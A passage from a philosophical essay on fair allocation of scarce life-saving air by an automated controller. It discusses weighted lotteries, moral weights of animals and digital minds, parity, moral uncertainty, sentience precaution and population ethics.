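Hirose's earlier paper, *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007), argues that we should distribute the good of being saved, not chances of it. If a coin toss were enough to show equal concern, it would be fair to toss a coin for two loaves and give both to one hungry person. This is a good reason not to hold a lottery when we can share the loaves, but it is less clear what follows when there is only one supply of air that cannot be divided.

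His other objection is to the way the lottery combines people's chances. Suppose Ada is in one room and Bo and Cleo are in the other. A proportional lottery gives each of them a one-third chance, then lets Bo and Cleo pool theirs. Hirose asks why they may do this if the aim was to give everyone the same chance. Without pooling, we could give each room a one-third chance of getting the air, but a third of the time neither room would get it. That would be a waste, and raising the two chances equally until nothing is wasted gives each room a half, as Taurek's coin does. If pooling is allowed, we could also draw the name of someone who will die and let that person's companions die too. Bo and Cleo would then die two times out of three, just because there are two of them.

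Saunders answers by drawing names to leave out, but without pooling. If the first name is Ada's, the conflict is over, and we save both Bo and Cleo. If it is Bo's, we still have to choose between Ada and Cleo, so we draw again. If it is Cleo's, we draw again between Ada and Bo. Ada then has a one-third chance of being saved. There is also a one-third chance that we save both Bo and Cleo, a one-sixth chance that we save only Bo, and a one-sixth chance that we save only Cleo. But if Cleo has won and the air is on its way to her room, there is no reason to keep it from Bo. Saving him as well is a Pareto improvement, meaning it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If we always save Bo and Cleo together, the chances are one third for Ada and two thirds for the other two, as in the proportional lottery.

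The same thing happens with two groups of any size. If we draw names until one room has none left, the other room contains the person who would have come last in a complete draw, and everyone is equally likely to be that person. The procedure also explains why companions should share a winner's luck but not a loser's, since adding someone to the winning side harms nobody, while adding them to the losing side kills them for no reason.

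Saunders's defence shows that Ada can lose a weighted lottery without being treated unfairly, since her name was as likely as any other to come up first. To show that tossing a fair coin would have been unfair to Bo and Cleo, Saunders also needs the argument that each person should make a difference.

In *The New Taurek Problem*, Hirose imagines six crew members on a sinking ship with two lifeboats that hold five each. We can reach only one boat, but we can tell the crew by radio how to split up. Hirose argues that Timmermann must be indifferent between putting three in each boat and putting five in one and one in the other, because everyone has a lottery ticket either way. To prefer the uneven split, Timmermann would have to compare totals, which he wants to avoid.

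But the crew have their own reasons to prefer it. If they draw lots for who goes alone and we then hold Timmermann's lottery, each has about a 72 per cent chance of living, against 50 per cent if they split evenly. If we skipped the lottery and went to the boat with five, each one's chance would rise to about 83 per cent. Timmermann can recommend this for each crew member's sake without adding their losses together.

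### One against a million

Lawlor wants to give weight both to saving more people and to giving everyone a chance. He has some sympathy with weighted lotteries, but thinks they combine these two values in the wrong way. In a weighted lottery between one person and a million, the one could win, and we would then have to let a million people die, which we could have avoided by not holding the lottery. He admits that he has little more to say to anyone who doesn't share this intuition.

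In the student essay *Is Saving More Lives Always Better?*, Reich (2022) argues that we may save the few if they win a weighted lottery, and that fairness justifies risking the loss of the million. Hirose thinks that such a small chance makes the lottery deceptive, because it only appears to offer the lone person something. Reich replies that the lottery is realistic, because a fair procedure doesn't guarantee equal results. She also denies that a lottery lets the rescuer escape responsibility, since the rescuer is responsible for choosing to hold it.

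Reich's reply to the charge of deception seems right, as long as someone tells the lone person the odds. It is harder to judge whether giving that person a chance justifies the expected loss of life. The lottery gives one person roughly a one-in-a-million chance of living, but it carries the same chance of losing almost a million lives, which averages out to slightly less than one life lost. If Henning is right that a chance is worth only the survival it may bring, the lone person's chance is far too little to make up for that loss, and only fairness can justify the lottery.

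We can compare cases by dividing the average loss by the number of people in the smaller group, which gives (n − m)/(m + n). The loss per person in the smaller group is then a third of a life with two people against one, two thirds with five against one, and nearly a whole life with a million against one. With 1,000,001 against 1,000,000, it is about one two-millionth of a life. This fits Lawlor's observation that one against two seems a real dilemma while one against a million doesn't. Someone who shares his view could hold the lottery only when this loss per person is small enough.

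### People the rescuer didn't see

Adams raises a different objection, about what happens when the rescuer learns more after the draw. John sees one person on one rock and two on another, and can reach only one rock before the tide does. He holds a proportional lottery, which selects the first rock. As he swims towards it, he notices a third person on the second rock, so he draws again with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and this time the lottery selects the second rock. He then notices one more person on each rock, so there are now two on the first and four on the second.

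John's first lottery gave the rocks chances of 1/3 and 2/3, which are also the right chances for two people against four. If all that matters is giving each group its proper chance, he should follow that lottery's result and save the people on the first rock. But a moment ago he had to save those on the second rock, and the only change since then is that each side has gained one person. Adams argues that if the two newcomers matter equally, they can't reverse John's duty, although they might require him to draw again.

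Timmermann's lottery avoids this problem because people John hadn't seen never had a ticket. If a fourth person turns up after a draw among three, John doesn't have to start over. He can give her a one in four chance of replacing the winner, which leaves all four with the same chance. A controller whose sensors found another occupant could do the same, so this objection favours giving tickets to individuals but doesn't rule out weighted lotteries.

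### When someone belongs to two groups

Gerard Vong's work deals with cases where, unlike in those so far, people can belong to more than one group. *Constrained Fairness in Distribution* (Hausman 2022) discusses one in which we can save only one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. A lottery can give all six people the same chance only by saving no one. Vong suggests giving each couple a one-in-four chance, so A and D each have a one-in-two chance and the others have one in four.

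To see how the methods differ, suppose a rescue boat can take one of two routes. The north route would save Ann, Bill and Chuck, and the south route would save Chuck and Diane, so Chuck is saved either way.

If we give each route a chance in proportion to the number of people on it, the north route gets 3/5 and the south route 2/5. Under Timmermann's lottery, a win for Ann or Bill sends the boat north and a win for Diane sends it south. If Chuck wins, we still have to choose, because he is on both routes, so we draw again among the other three. The north route's chance is then 1/2 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 2/3.

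Vong's method gives each person a share of one quarter. Ann's and Bill's shares go entirely to the north route, and Diane's goes to the south. Chuck's is split in proportion to the number of people on each route who would be left behind if the boat went the other way, which is two on the north route and one on the south. The north route gets 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6, which is again 2/3. This seems right, since Chuck will live anyway and the real conflict is between two people and one. If the routes were weighted by the number of people on each, Chuck's presence would raise Diane's chance for no good reason.

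Under Vong's method, though, adding pointless options can change a route's chance of being chosen. Suppose the boat could also pick up just Ann and Bill, or just Bill and Chuck. Nobody would choose either trip, because the north route saves the same two people and one more. Hausman shows that adding these trips to the list still raises the north route's chance from 2/3 to 11/16. Deleting such options first avoids this, but it is still troubling that a theory of fairness needs this precaution.

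With larger groups, these lotteries can lead us to save far fewer people than we could. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, consider a thousand people of whom we can save the first 500, the last 500, or any two. Timmermann's lottery, repeated until the choice is settled, saves only two people slightly more than half the time. Vong finds this deeply implausible, and under his own method it happens only a third of the time. But if the small groups have three members, Vong's method saves 500 people only a quarter of the time.

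Tank and colleagues suggest scoring lotteries on a scale instead of looking for a test that each must pass. Their measure divides the average number of people saved by the largest number we could have saved. In variant (ii), this gives 0.6 for a coin, 0.87 for a proportional lottery and 1 for always saving the larger group. In the case of the thousand people, Timmermann's lottery scores about 0.50 and Vong's about 0.67.

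Hausman doubts that any formula should settle how to balance equal chances against the number of people helped. He thinks the balance depends on the good being distributed. If we can use a lifesaving medicine either to treat 998 people or to give everyone an equal chance by treating only 500, we should treat the 998. If we are giving out seats at a presidential inauguration, equal chances may matter more. An engineer could follow this advice by writing different rules for different goods, giving the number of people helped much more weight when allocating air than when allocating theatre tickets.

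### One human against three pigs

To use a weighted lottery in variant (iii), we have to decide how many tickets a pig gets. Part of the answer comes from Broome's view that a stronger claim should get a proportionally better chance. Segal's *Fair Bias* (2004) turns this into a formula for two people who would gain u and v from the good. The first person gets it with probability u/(u + v), so if they would gain 30 and 15, their chances are two thirds and one third. Kamm's procedure covers groups of people whose claims are equal.

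Two further steps are our own. We treat a pig's moral weight as the strength of its claim, and we add up the weights in each room to get that room's share of the tickets:

chance for a room = total moral weight in that room ÷ total moral weight in both rooms

At a weight of 0.5, the human gets two tickets and each pig gets one, so the human has two of the five tickets. The alternative lottery gives every being one ticket. The table compares both lotteries with the other rules, counting the human's survival as 1 and each pig's as 0.5.

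| Rule | Human's chance | Average weighted welfare saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Lottery by moral weight | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Lottery per head | 0.25 | 1.375 |
| Sum rule | 0 | 1.5 |
| Strongest single claim | 1 | 1 |

The lottery per head does better than the lottery by weight here only because the pigs have the larger total weight, so favouring them raises the average. If each pig had a weight of 0.1, the lottery per head would save an average weight of 0.475 and the lottery by weight about 0.84. A lottery per head makes most sense to someone who thinks every life counts equally, but that person would also reject the weights in the last column. A lottery per head also rewards anyone who can copy a digital mind to get more tickets.

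The figure of 0.4 is less secure than it seems, because Segal shows that the two rules we combined rest on different ways of valuing outcomes. The formula for two people maximises the sum of the square roots of their average gains, while Kamm's procedure for groups maximises the product of everyone's average gains. Applied to the rooms, the first standard gives the human a chance of about 18 per cent and the second gives her 25 per cent. Anyone who defends 40 per cent therefore has to argue for it directly, perhaps by saying that a claim half as strong deserves half as many tickets.

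### Losing to a bee

Suppose Room B contains a single bee. A lottery per head would give the human and the bee equal chances, which few people could accept. If we use the earlier rough estimate that a worker bee's lifetime range is 0.01 per cent of a human's, a lottery by weight would give the bee a 1 in 10,001 chance. If this choice arose in ten thousand buildings, we would expect about one human to die so that a bee could live.

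On average, the lottery loses only about as much welfare as one bee's life contains. But if the human loses, she has a serious complaint, because the controller knew her claim was ten thousand times stronger than the bee's and let her die anyway. She would not have this complaint after losing a draw to another human, whose claim was as strong as hers. The lottery also gives the bee very little, since it takes one chance in 10,001 from the human and gives it to a being with a ten-thousandth as much to gain.

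### A life against a million sore throats

Weighted lotteries handle small additional benefits well. Suppose each room holds one person, and the air would also cure a sore throat for the person in Room B. The sum rule would always choose Room B. If a sore throat counts for a hundred-thousandth of a life, a weighted lottery raises Room B's chance above one half by only about two and a half in a million.

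Weighted lotteries do much worse when the small claims are numerous. Reich describes a case of Scanlon's in which an engineer called Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room, and we can save him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should save Jones however many people are watching. If the competing claims were a million sore throats instead, they would add up to ten lives, and the dying person would have only one chance in eleven of being saved. The sum rule would give her no chance, so the lottery is an improvement, but someone who thinks sore throats are irrelevant when a life is at stake will find one chance in eleven almost as bad.

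### Cut-offs

Giving some beings no tickets is the obvious remedy, but it conflicts with Broome's view, as Segal quotes it, that "weaker claims require some satisfaction". Vong (2017), in *Measuring a Neglected Type of Lottery Unfairness*, argues that a person who should have had a 50 per cent chance but gets 40 per cent suffers an often overlooked kind of unfairness. By the same reasoning, a bee that should have had one chance in 10,001 and gets none suffers some unfairness too. This unfairness is negligible if we measure it by the gap between the bee's fair chance and its actual chance, but about as great as it can be if we measure it by the share of its fair chance that the bee loses. The gap seems the better measure if a chance matters only because of the survival it may bring.

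We could hold a lottery only if the weaker side would win at least once in a thousand draws. This rule excludes the bee, but it also excludes the lone human facing a million others, even though that human's claim is as strong as anyone's. It doesn't exclude the people with sore throats, because together they would win ten times out of eleven.

Alternatively, we could apply the threshold to each being's own claim, and give no ticket to anyone whose claim is less than a thousandth of the strongest one. This keeps the lone human and excludes the sore throats, but it would also exclude bees, however many there were. It would also turn tiny differences into drastic ones. If a thousand animals each had a weight of 0.0009, the human facing them would be certain to live, but at 0.0011 each, her chance would fall to 48 per cent. Tank and colleagues make this objection to thresholds in general, though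 they allow that a threshold can have practical uses, as when a hospital with scarce resources excludes patients whose chance of survival is below 30 per cent.

A combination works better, although none of these writers proposes it. We first remove claims that fail Lohmar's test because they are too small both in absolute terms and relative to what the being could ever have. We then exclude a side only if its strongest claim and its total weight are each less than a thousandth of the other side's.

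| Weaker claims | Cut-off on chance | Cut-off on each claim | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bee against a human | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| 100,000 bees against a human | included | excluded | included |
| One human against a million | excluded | included | included |
| A million sore throats against a life | included | excluded | excluded |

The figure of a thousandth is arbitrary, but little depends on it, because the combined cut-off excludes only sides that would have had less than one chance in a thousand anyway. A side just above the line therefore does hardly better than one just below it. The single bee is excluded even at Rethink Priorities' 95th percentile, where its lifetime range is still less than a thousandth of ours.

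The case of the 100,000 bees is harder because their weights add up to ten, which would give the human in Room A one chance in eleven. A cut-off for tiny chances would not change this result, so anyone who finds it unacceptable has to reject either Lohmar's view that bees' lives are relevant to ours or the estimate of what a bee's life is worth.

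## Choosing when weights are incomparable or unknown

To decide between one human and 100,000 bees, a chooser needs to know what a bee's life is worth compared with a human's. Sometimes this comparison doesn't settle the choice. The two totals may be equal, or there may be no fact about which is greater. She may also not know whether one of the beings is sentient, or which moral view to trust. Tossing a coin is fair in some of these cases and merely harmless in others, but it can also be a mistake.

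### Picking between equals

A shopper facing forty identical tins of soup takes one without any reason to prefer it to the others. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking, in a paper in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977). The legal scholar Sunstein explains in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing* that we choose when we have reasons for taking one option over another, and pick when we are indifferent between them. In variant (i), with one human in each room, the controller's designer may be indifferent in this sense while caring a great deal about both people, because the designer has no preference about which of them survives.

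Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking, such as ventilating whichever room comes to mind, from using a formal lottery, such as a coin toss. The two are equally good if only totals matter, but if Broome is right about fairness, the coin is better because it gives both people the same chance. The difference is greater for software than for people, because a program that doesn't draw lots has to break ties by some fixed feature, such as the lower room number, and every tie in every building would then go the same way.

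Exact ties are rare once the weights have decimals. Three pigs at exactly a third each tie with one human, but at 0.3334 each they total 1.0002, and a controller following the sum rule would let the human die over a difference far smaller than the error in any estimate of a pig's weight. The designer could treat totals within, say, 10 per cent of each other as tied, but a tiny difference would still matter at the edge of that margin, where the human's chance would jump from zero to a half when the pigs' total fell just inside it.

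### One more hen

Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that under rational choice theory, no choice is difficult in principle. If the aim is to maximise some value, the only difficulty is in the calculation. This is because the theory treats any two options as either ranked or tied, so a person who prefers neither must be indifferent.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a test for real indifference, which Danan's *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* develops formally. If someone is indifferent between two options, adding any bonus to one, however small, should make her choose it. If she prefers one option, a small enough bonus on the other won't change her mind.

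Suppose the designer compares one human in Room A with three pigs in Room B and can't say that saving either is better. She then learns that Room B also contains a hen. Saving three pigs and a hen is better than saving three pigs alone, so if the two options were equal before, saving those in Room B should now be better. If she still can't say which option is better, they weren't equal.

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) reconstructs an argument of this form by the philosopher Ruth Chang, using her example of two desserts. You taste an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither seems tastier. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but the pie with cream still doesn't seem tastier than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet weren't equally tasty. Chang concludes that they are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better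 and they aren't equal. Unlike equality, parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

One could object that you just don't know which dessert is tastier. Chang replies that you have tasted both, and nobody is better placed than you to know how they taste to you. This reply doesn't work for the pigs, because no designer has lived as a pig. If a designer doubts that the hen settles the choice, that may be because the rooms are on a par, or because she has only a vague idea of what a pig's life is worth. If she could put definite probabilities on the possible weights, she could compare two expected totals, and the hen would break a tie between them.

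Others would say that the options can't be compared at all. Chang answers that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which would make no sense if no comparison were possible. It also seems odd to call humans and pigs incomparable when nearly everyone would save a human's life rather than spare a pig a slight chill. The digital mind in variant (iv) is a better candidate for incomparability, since its feelings, if it has any, might not be on the same scale as ours.

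The hen test also has to be about which outcome is better, not about what to do. If each room holds one human and the air would also cure a sore throat in Room B, many people would still toss a coin, because they think a sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Tossing a coin here doesn't show that the two people's claims to life are unequal.

### Not knowing who is with the hen

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes a person who has no preference between two options, and still has none after a small improvement to either. He says this may feel like "tortured ambivalence". He asks what she should do when one option has been improved but she doesn't know which.

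The puzzle arises in the two rooms if the sensors fail. The controller knows that one room holds the human and the other the three pigs, that either arrangement is equally likely, and that Room B also holds a hen. The designer has no preference between the human and the pigs, and adding a hen to either side doesn't change that.

| | Human in A, pigs in B | Pigs in A, human in B |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilate Room A | human survives | pigs survive |
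| Ventilate Room B | pigs and hen survive | human and hen survive |

If the designer reads down the columns, she has no reason to favour Room B, because she would have no preference if she knew which arrangement was the real one. If she reads along the rows, Room B is clearly better, because it offers the same even chance of saving the human or the pigs as Room A and also saves a hen either way.

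Hare thinks we should take the improved option. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports comparing the rows, even for people who can't rank every pair of outcomes. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from the puzzle and shows that no decision theory for such people can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that each seem plausible.

When the options are rescues, there is a further argument for Room B. The human and the pigs each have a 50 per cent chance of surviving whichever room gets the air. The hen is certain to survive if the controller ventilates Room B and certain to die otherwise. Room B is therefore the only choice that nobody has a reason to object to, because the hen has a very good reason to object to Room A. Tossing a coin would be a mistake, since it would halve the hen's chance of surviving without improving anyone else's.

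If the sensors recover and show that the pigs are with the hen, this argument no longer applies, because the human now has a reason to object to Room B. The designer faces her original problem again. Batman was in a similar position when he learned which hostage was alone, and people who thought it absurd for him to change his answer may think the same here.

Repeated draws can also waste lives. Suppose the controller could redirect the air once. It tosses a coin between the human and the room with the pigs and the hen, and the human wins. A minute later it can reconsider, but by then it is too late to save the hen. If it tosses again and the pigs win, the hen has died needlessly, because the controller could have saved her along with the same three pigs. With a fair coin, this happens a quarter of the time. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* studies sequences of choices between goods that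 we can't compare, such as a diving holiday and a safari, and argues that someone without complete preferences can still make these choices rationally. The controller could do so by sticking to its first draw, or by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

### Whether a machine may settle hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes hard choices, in which the options are on a par, from other cases without a clear winner. She thinks it is always permissible to flip a coin if we are uncertain, if the options are incomparable, or if a vague concept leaves the answer open. When options are on a par, she thinks how they compare never makes a coin flip permissible, though there may be outside reasons for one, such as saving time.

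According to Goodman, Chang thinks that when the reasons we already have don't settle the choice, we should instead commit to one of the options, which gives us a new reason to take it. Someone torn between two careers, for example, can decide to be the kind of person who becomes a doctor. We can also drift, which means taking an option without committing to it, but Goodman thinks drifting can be very wrong when the stakes are high.

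Goodman argues from this that AI systems can't resolve hard choices and shouldn't try. Machine learning requires an objective function, which turns everything good and bad about a result into a single number. One number can only be larger than, smaller than, or equal to another, so the function can't represent parity. Systems that learn their objective by watching people have the same problem, because people facing a hard choice may have no settled preference until they commit themselves. His main example is an algorithm that recommends job applicants and is supposed to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such systems, and some of the main ones conflict in nearly all cases. Goodman thinks several of them are on a par, so people have to commit to one before an engineer can build it in.

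The argument about numbers proves less than Goodman claims. A program could calculate the pigs' total twice, using a low and a high estimate of a pig's weight, and report no winner whenever the human's total falls between the two results. Chang herself proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices, so that people can be involved in them. In a power failure there is no time to ask anyone, so whoever writes the rule has to make the commitment beforehand. Goodman can accept this, since he allows a system to carry out a commitment that people have made.

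A commitment is less clearly the right way to settle a conflict between others. A person who commits to a career has to live with the result herself. But if the designer commits to putting humans first, the pigs die because of what she stands for, as the human would if she committed to the pigs. A similar complaint applies to Taurek's rescuer, who may give the drug to David because he likes him. A coin toss would give both sides a chance, and the reason to use one would be fairness to the occupants, which doesn't depend on which outcome is better. So even if Chang is right that parity alone never justifies a coin toss, the controller might still have a good reason to use one.

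### Three rules for moral doubt

The designer may instead think that one room is better but not know which, because she isn't sure which moral view is correct. Suppose her credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is 0.6 in a view on which saving the human is better by 1, and 0.4 in a view on which saving the pigs is better by 3.

If she follows her favourite theory, the controller saves the human. If she maximises expected value, she multiplies each advantage by her credence in the theory that implies it. This gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the human and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the pigs, so the controller saves the pigs. Under proportional chances, the controller draws lots, with a 60% chance of saving the human and a 40% chance of saving the pigs.

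| Rule | Human's chance | Chance of doing what the correct view favours | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected value | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Proportional chances | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A random draw is never the best option, because someone who wants to be right as often as possible should save the human, and someone who cares about how much is at stake should save the pigs.

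Each of the other two rules has serious problems, however. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the favourite theory depends on how we count theories. If the designer notices that her human-first view comes in two versions, each with a credence of 0.3, her favourite theory becomes the one that favours the pigs, though she is still 60 per cent confident that the human should live. She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is still to save the human, but then the size of the pigs' advantage, whether 3 or 3,000, would make no difference.

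Maximising expected value has the opposite fault, which Newberry and Ord call fanaticism. A view that she hardly believes can determine what she does if the values it assigns are large enough. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that saving the human is better by 1, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a view on which saving the pigs is better by 100. Saving the pigs then has the higher expected value, by 1 to 0.99.

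The 3 is also hard to justify. Each view can rank the rooms, and perhaps measure how much better one is by its own standards, but no widely accepted method converts one view's units into another's. One suggestion is to give every view equal influence by putting them all on the same scale. With only two options, that makes both advantages equal, and the human wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The verdict for the pigs therefore depends entirely on comparing units across views, which many philosophers doubt we can do.

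### A parliament of moral views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested handling such doubts by imagining a parliament. Each moral view sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and we do what they decide. Bostrom called this "a kind of metaphor" and didn't think it was exactly correct. Newberry and Ord develop it further.

They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. This gives even a small minority something to bargain with. The delegates bargain and vote as though there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes then wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

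The deception gives the majority a reason to negotiate. Suppose there will be two power failures. On Monday the choice is between a human's life and three pigs' lives, and on Tuesday between sparing a human a headache and saving three hundred pigs. The 60 human-first delegates think 10 points are at stake on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and the 40 delegates for the pigs think the reverse. If the majority always won, the human-first delegates would win both votes and score 11, so they would have no reason to negotiate. If the delegates expect lotteries, the human-first side's expected score is only 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 points, and the other side's is 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. A deal that gives each side the day it cares about more is worth 10 points to both, so all the delegates vote for it and no lottery is needed.

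In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry for dinner. She has a credence of 40 per cent that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10 per cent that all animals' welfare does, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always forbidden. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she should order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The clams are the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her moral parliament would probably settle on the curry, since few delegates would choose it first but none would strongly object.

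The original conflict between a human and three pigs allows no such compromise. There is only a single vote on two options, so the 40 delegates who favor the pigs have no other votes to trade. The human wins, no matter how much more those delegates think is at stake.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge a more general defect. Suppose a third room holds a digital mind, and the designer divides her credence equally among three views. The first ranks the human first, then the pigs, then the software. The second ranks the pigs first, then the software, then the human. The third ranks the software first, then the human, then the pigs. The human beats the pigs, the pigs beat the software, and the software beats the human, each by two votes to one. Which being survives then depends on which two rooms lose power. The delegates can also make a series of separate decisions that is worse, according to every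 view, than some other series. They could avoid this by deciding everything in one session, but no one could work out what they would agree to.

The proposal is also vague, because countries disagree about how a parliament should work and moral philosophers have no better answer. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) replaces the imagined debate with the mathematical theory of bargaining.

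Drawing lots between moral views would be hard to justify. Drawing lots between two people can be fair to them because each has a claim, but a moral view has no welfare that ignoring it could harm. The best argument for drawing lots between views is that it spreads the risk. Suppose the same choice arises in a thousand buildings. If the designer always saves the human, there is a 40 per cent chance that she gets it wrong every time. If each building draws lots at 60 to 40, she gets it wrong about 400 or 600 times, depending on which view is correct. Drawing lots makes a thousand mistakes very unlikely, but it raises the average number from 400 to 480.

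### When sentience is in doubt

Chang compares choosing under uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, where a coin toss is harmless. This fits two rooms with identical computers if nobody has any idea which is more likely to be sentient. In variant (iv), only the room with the software is a black box. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the software is sentient, and that if it is, it has as much at stake as the human. Its expected weight is then 0.1, compared with 1 for her. Tossing a fair coin would halve her chance of survival to protect something that probably feels nothing.

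A strict precautionary rule gives a different answer. If we must treat anything that might be sentient as though it were, the software counts for 1, variant (iv) becomes a tie, and the controller tosses the coin.

Jonathan Birch's framework, in *The Edge of Sentience*, is less strict. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe it, it starts with a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, on purpose or through negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the people responsible don't take proportionate precautions. Birch then asks which beings are "sentience candidates". To qualify, a being must have a realistic possibility of sentience, based on evidence, that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and there must be enough evidence to work out what might harm it and how to prevent that harm. He includes all adult vertebrates and insects, along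 with any AI systems with the computational features that certain theories associate with sentience. He treats insect larvae and spiders only as priorities for further research.

In the case of the two rooms, this framework is most useful before the power fails. If the software is a sentience candidate, it would be negligent to install it without asking whether a second copy or a better cooling system would be a proportionate precaution. Once the power has failed and only one room can have air, the framework helps much less. Birch supports caution partly on the grounds that we usually do more harm by ignoring a sentient being than by protecting one that feels nothing. That is no longer true in a conflict like this, where protecting software that feels nothing kills a human. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar point about fishing, where caution about fish pain is a reason to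 ban it and caution about people's livelihoods is a reason to allow it.

Birch would have citizens' panels decide what is proportionate. A panel would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lot, so Birch's proposal may also involve a lottery, but it would select the people who decide rather than the being who gets the air.

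Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that panels of 150 to 450 people could discuss such technical questions properly, and they expect human members to favour humans. Such a panel would be far from representing every species by expected weight, which by their figure would require about a hundred insect representatives for each human one. They imagine a philosopher called Birch+, who keeps Birch's principles but drops the human panels because they are biased, and ends up with policies that hardly anyone would accept. Someone who finds those policies absurd can reject the principles or the estimate of insect sentience, but can't just point out that a human panel would never vote for the policies.

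### Letting experts set the odds

Dung (2023) argues in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* that a panel on AI suffering is justified only if it leads to better decisions. A democratic vote can make a policy legitimate even if it isn't the best one, because people are entitled to govern themselves. But a vote among humans can't legitimise suffering that humans inflict on machines, because the machines don't take part in the vote.

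Dung rejects two simpler approaches. Treating AI systems as incapable of suffering until there is strong evidence that they can suffer risks enormous harm, because software is easy to copy. Leaving the question to future science amounts to the same policy, because people will keep using the systems in the meantime. Dung has more sympathy for precaution, which treats every system whose sentience is in doubt as sentient, but warns that it could rule out much of AI research and its potential benefits. Dung prefers to weight a system's interests by the probability that it is sentient, so that if the probability is 50 per cent, its suffering counts for half as much as it would if the system were certainly sentient.

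The panel, a varied group of experts, supplies that probability. Its members discuss a particular kind of system, and each gives a credence and the reasons for it. One might rely on a theory of consciousness, and another on how intelligent the system seems or on whether its makers trained it to show signs of feeling. Others then check the reasons, and if an expert's credence depends on a mistake about what the system can do, those checking can give it less weight or estimate what it would have been without the mistake. The corrected list of reasons goes back to the panel for its next discussion.

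This is meant to make the guesses explicit so that people can criticise them. They are still guesses, and Dung doesn't claim otherwise. It also helps with the two rooms, because a controller can use a probability that a panel agreed on months before, but can't use the word "proportionate".

Knowing each mind's probability of sentience may still not be enough to decide. Suppose Room B contains eleven minds that each have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and as much at stake as a human if they are. Their expected weight is 1.1, so by expected value the controller should save them over the one human. If they are unrelated kinds of creature whose chances are independent, there is about a 31 per cent chance that none of them is sentient, in which case the human dies and no sentient being is saved. If they are copies of one program, either all of them are sentient or none are, and that chance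 is 90 per cent. Expected value treats the two cases alike. A designer who thinks they differ needs a rule that also takes into account the chance of saving no sentient being.

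## Choices that change which beings exist

The eleven minds in Room B were already running when the power failed. Somebody had decided to start them, and could instead have started one mind, a thousand, or a different program. Rules for choosing between existing beings don't cover that earlier decision, because the beings it affects most don't exist when it is made, and some never will.

### Different hens

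A farmer stocking a barn can choose a breed of chicken that grows fast and gets sore legs, or one that grows slowly and stays healthy. If the sore-legged birds' lives would still be worth living on the whole, it is hard to say whom the farmer would harm by choosing the fast breed. Those birds could never have belonged to the slow breed, so if he had chosen it, they wouldn't have hatched.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it also arises for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that who a person is seems to depend on which egg met which sperm, so conception a split second later would very probably have produced somebody else. In Derek Parfit's example, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But conserving the resources would have changed who had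 children and when, so the people who suffer from the shortage would very probably never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, the community hasn't made any of them worse off.

Most people still think the community acted wrongly. That judgment conflicts with the person-affecting intuition, which Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone". We could give up the intuition and say that a future with worse lives is worse even if it is worse for nobody. Or we could say that a choice can wrong people without making them worse off, as the farmer perhaps wrongs his chickens by giving them lives with avoidable pain.

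It isn't always clear whether changing software changes which being exists. An engineer who fixes a fault that makes a running program miserable presumably helps that program. If she deletes the program and trains a calmer one, she has replaced it. Many updates would fall between these two cases.

### Ten good lives or ten thousand poor ones

Suppose a designer can create either ten beings with a welfare of 50 each or ten thousand with a welfare of 0.1 each. None of these beings exists yet, and her choice affects no one else. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, so a life at 0.1 is barely worth living.

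On the total view, the better outcome has more welfare in total, and on the average view, it has more welfare per being. On a critical-level view, each life adds its welfare minus a fixed amount to the total, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that amount. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody.

| View | Ten beings at 50 | Ten thousand at 0.1 | Better outcome |
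|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | ten thousand |
| Average | 50 | 0.1 | ten |
| Critical level of 1 | 490 | −9,000 | ten |
| Person-affecting | worse for nobody | worse for nobody | neither |

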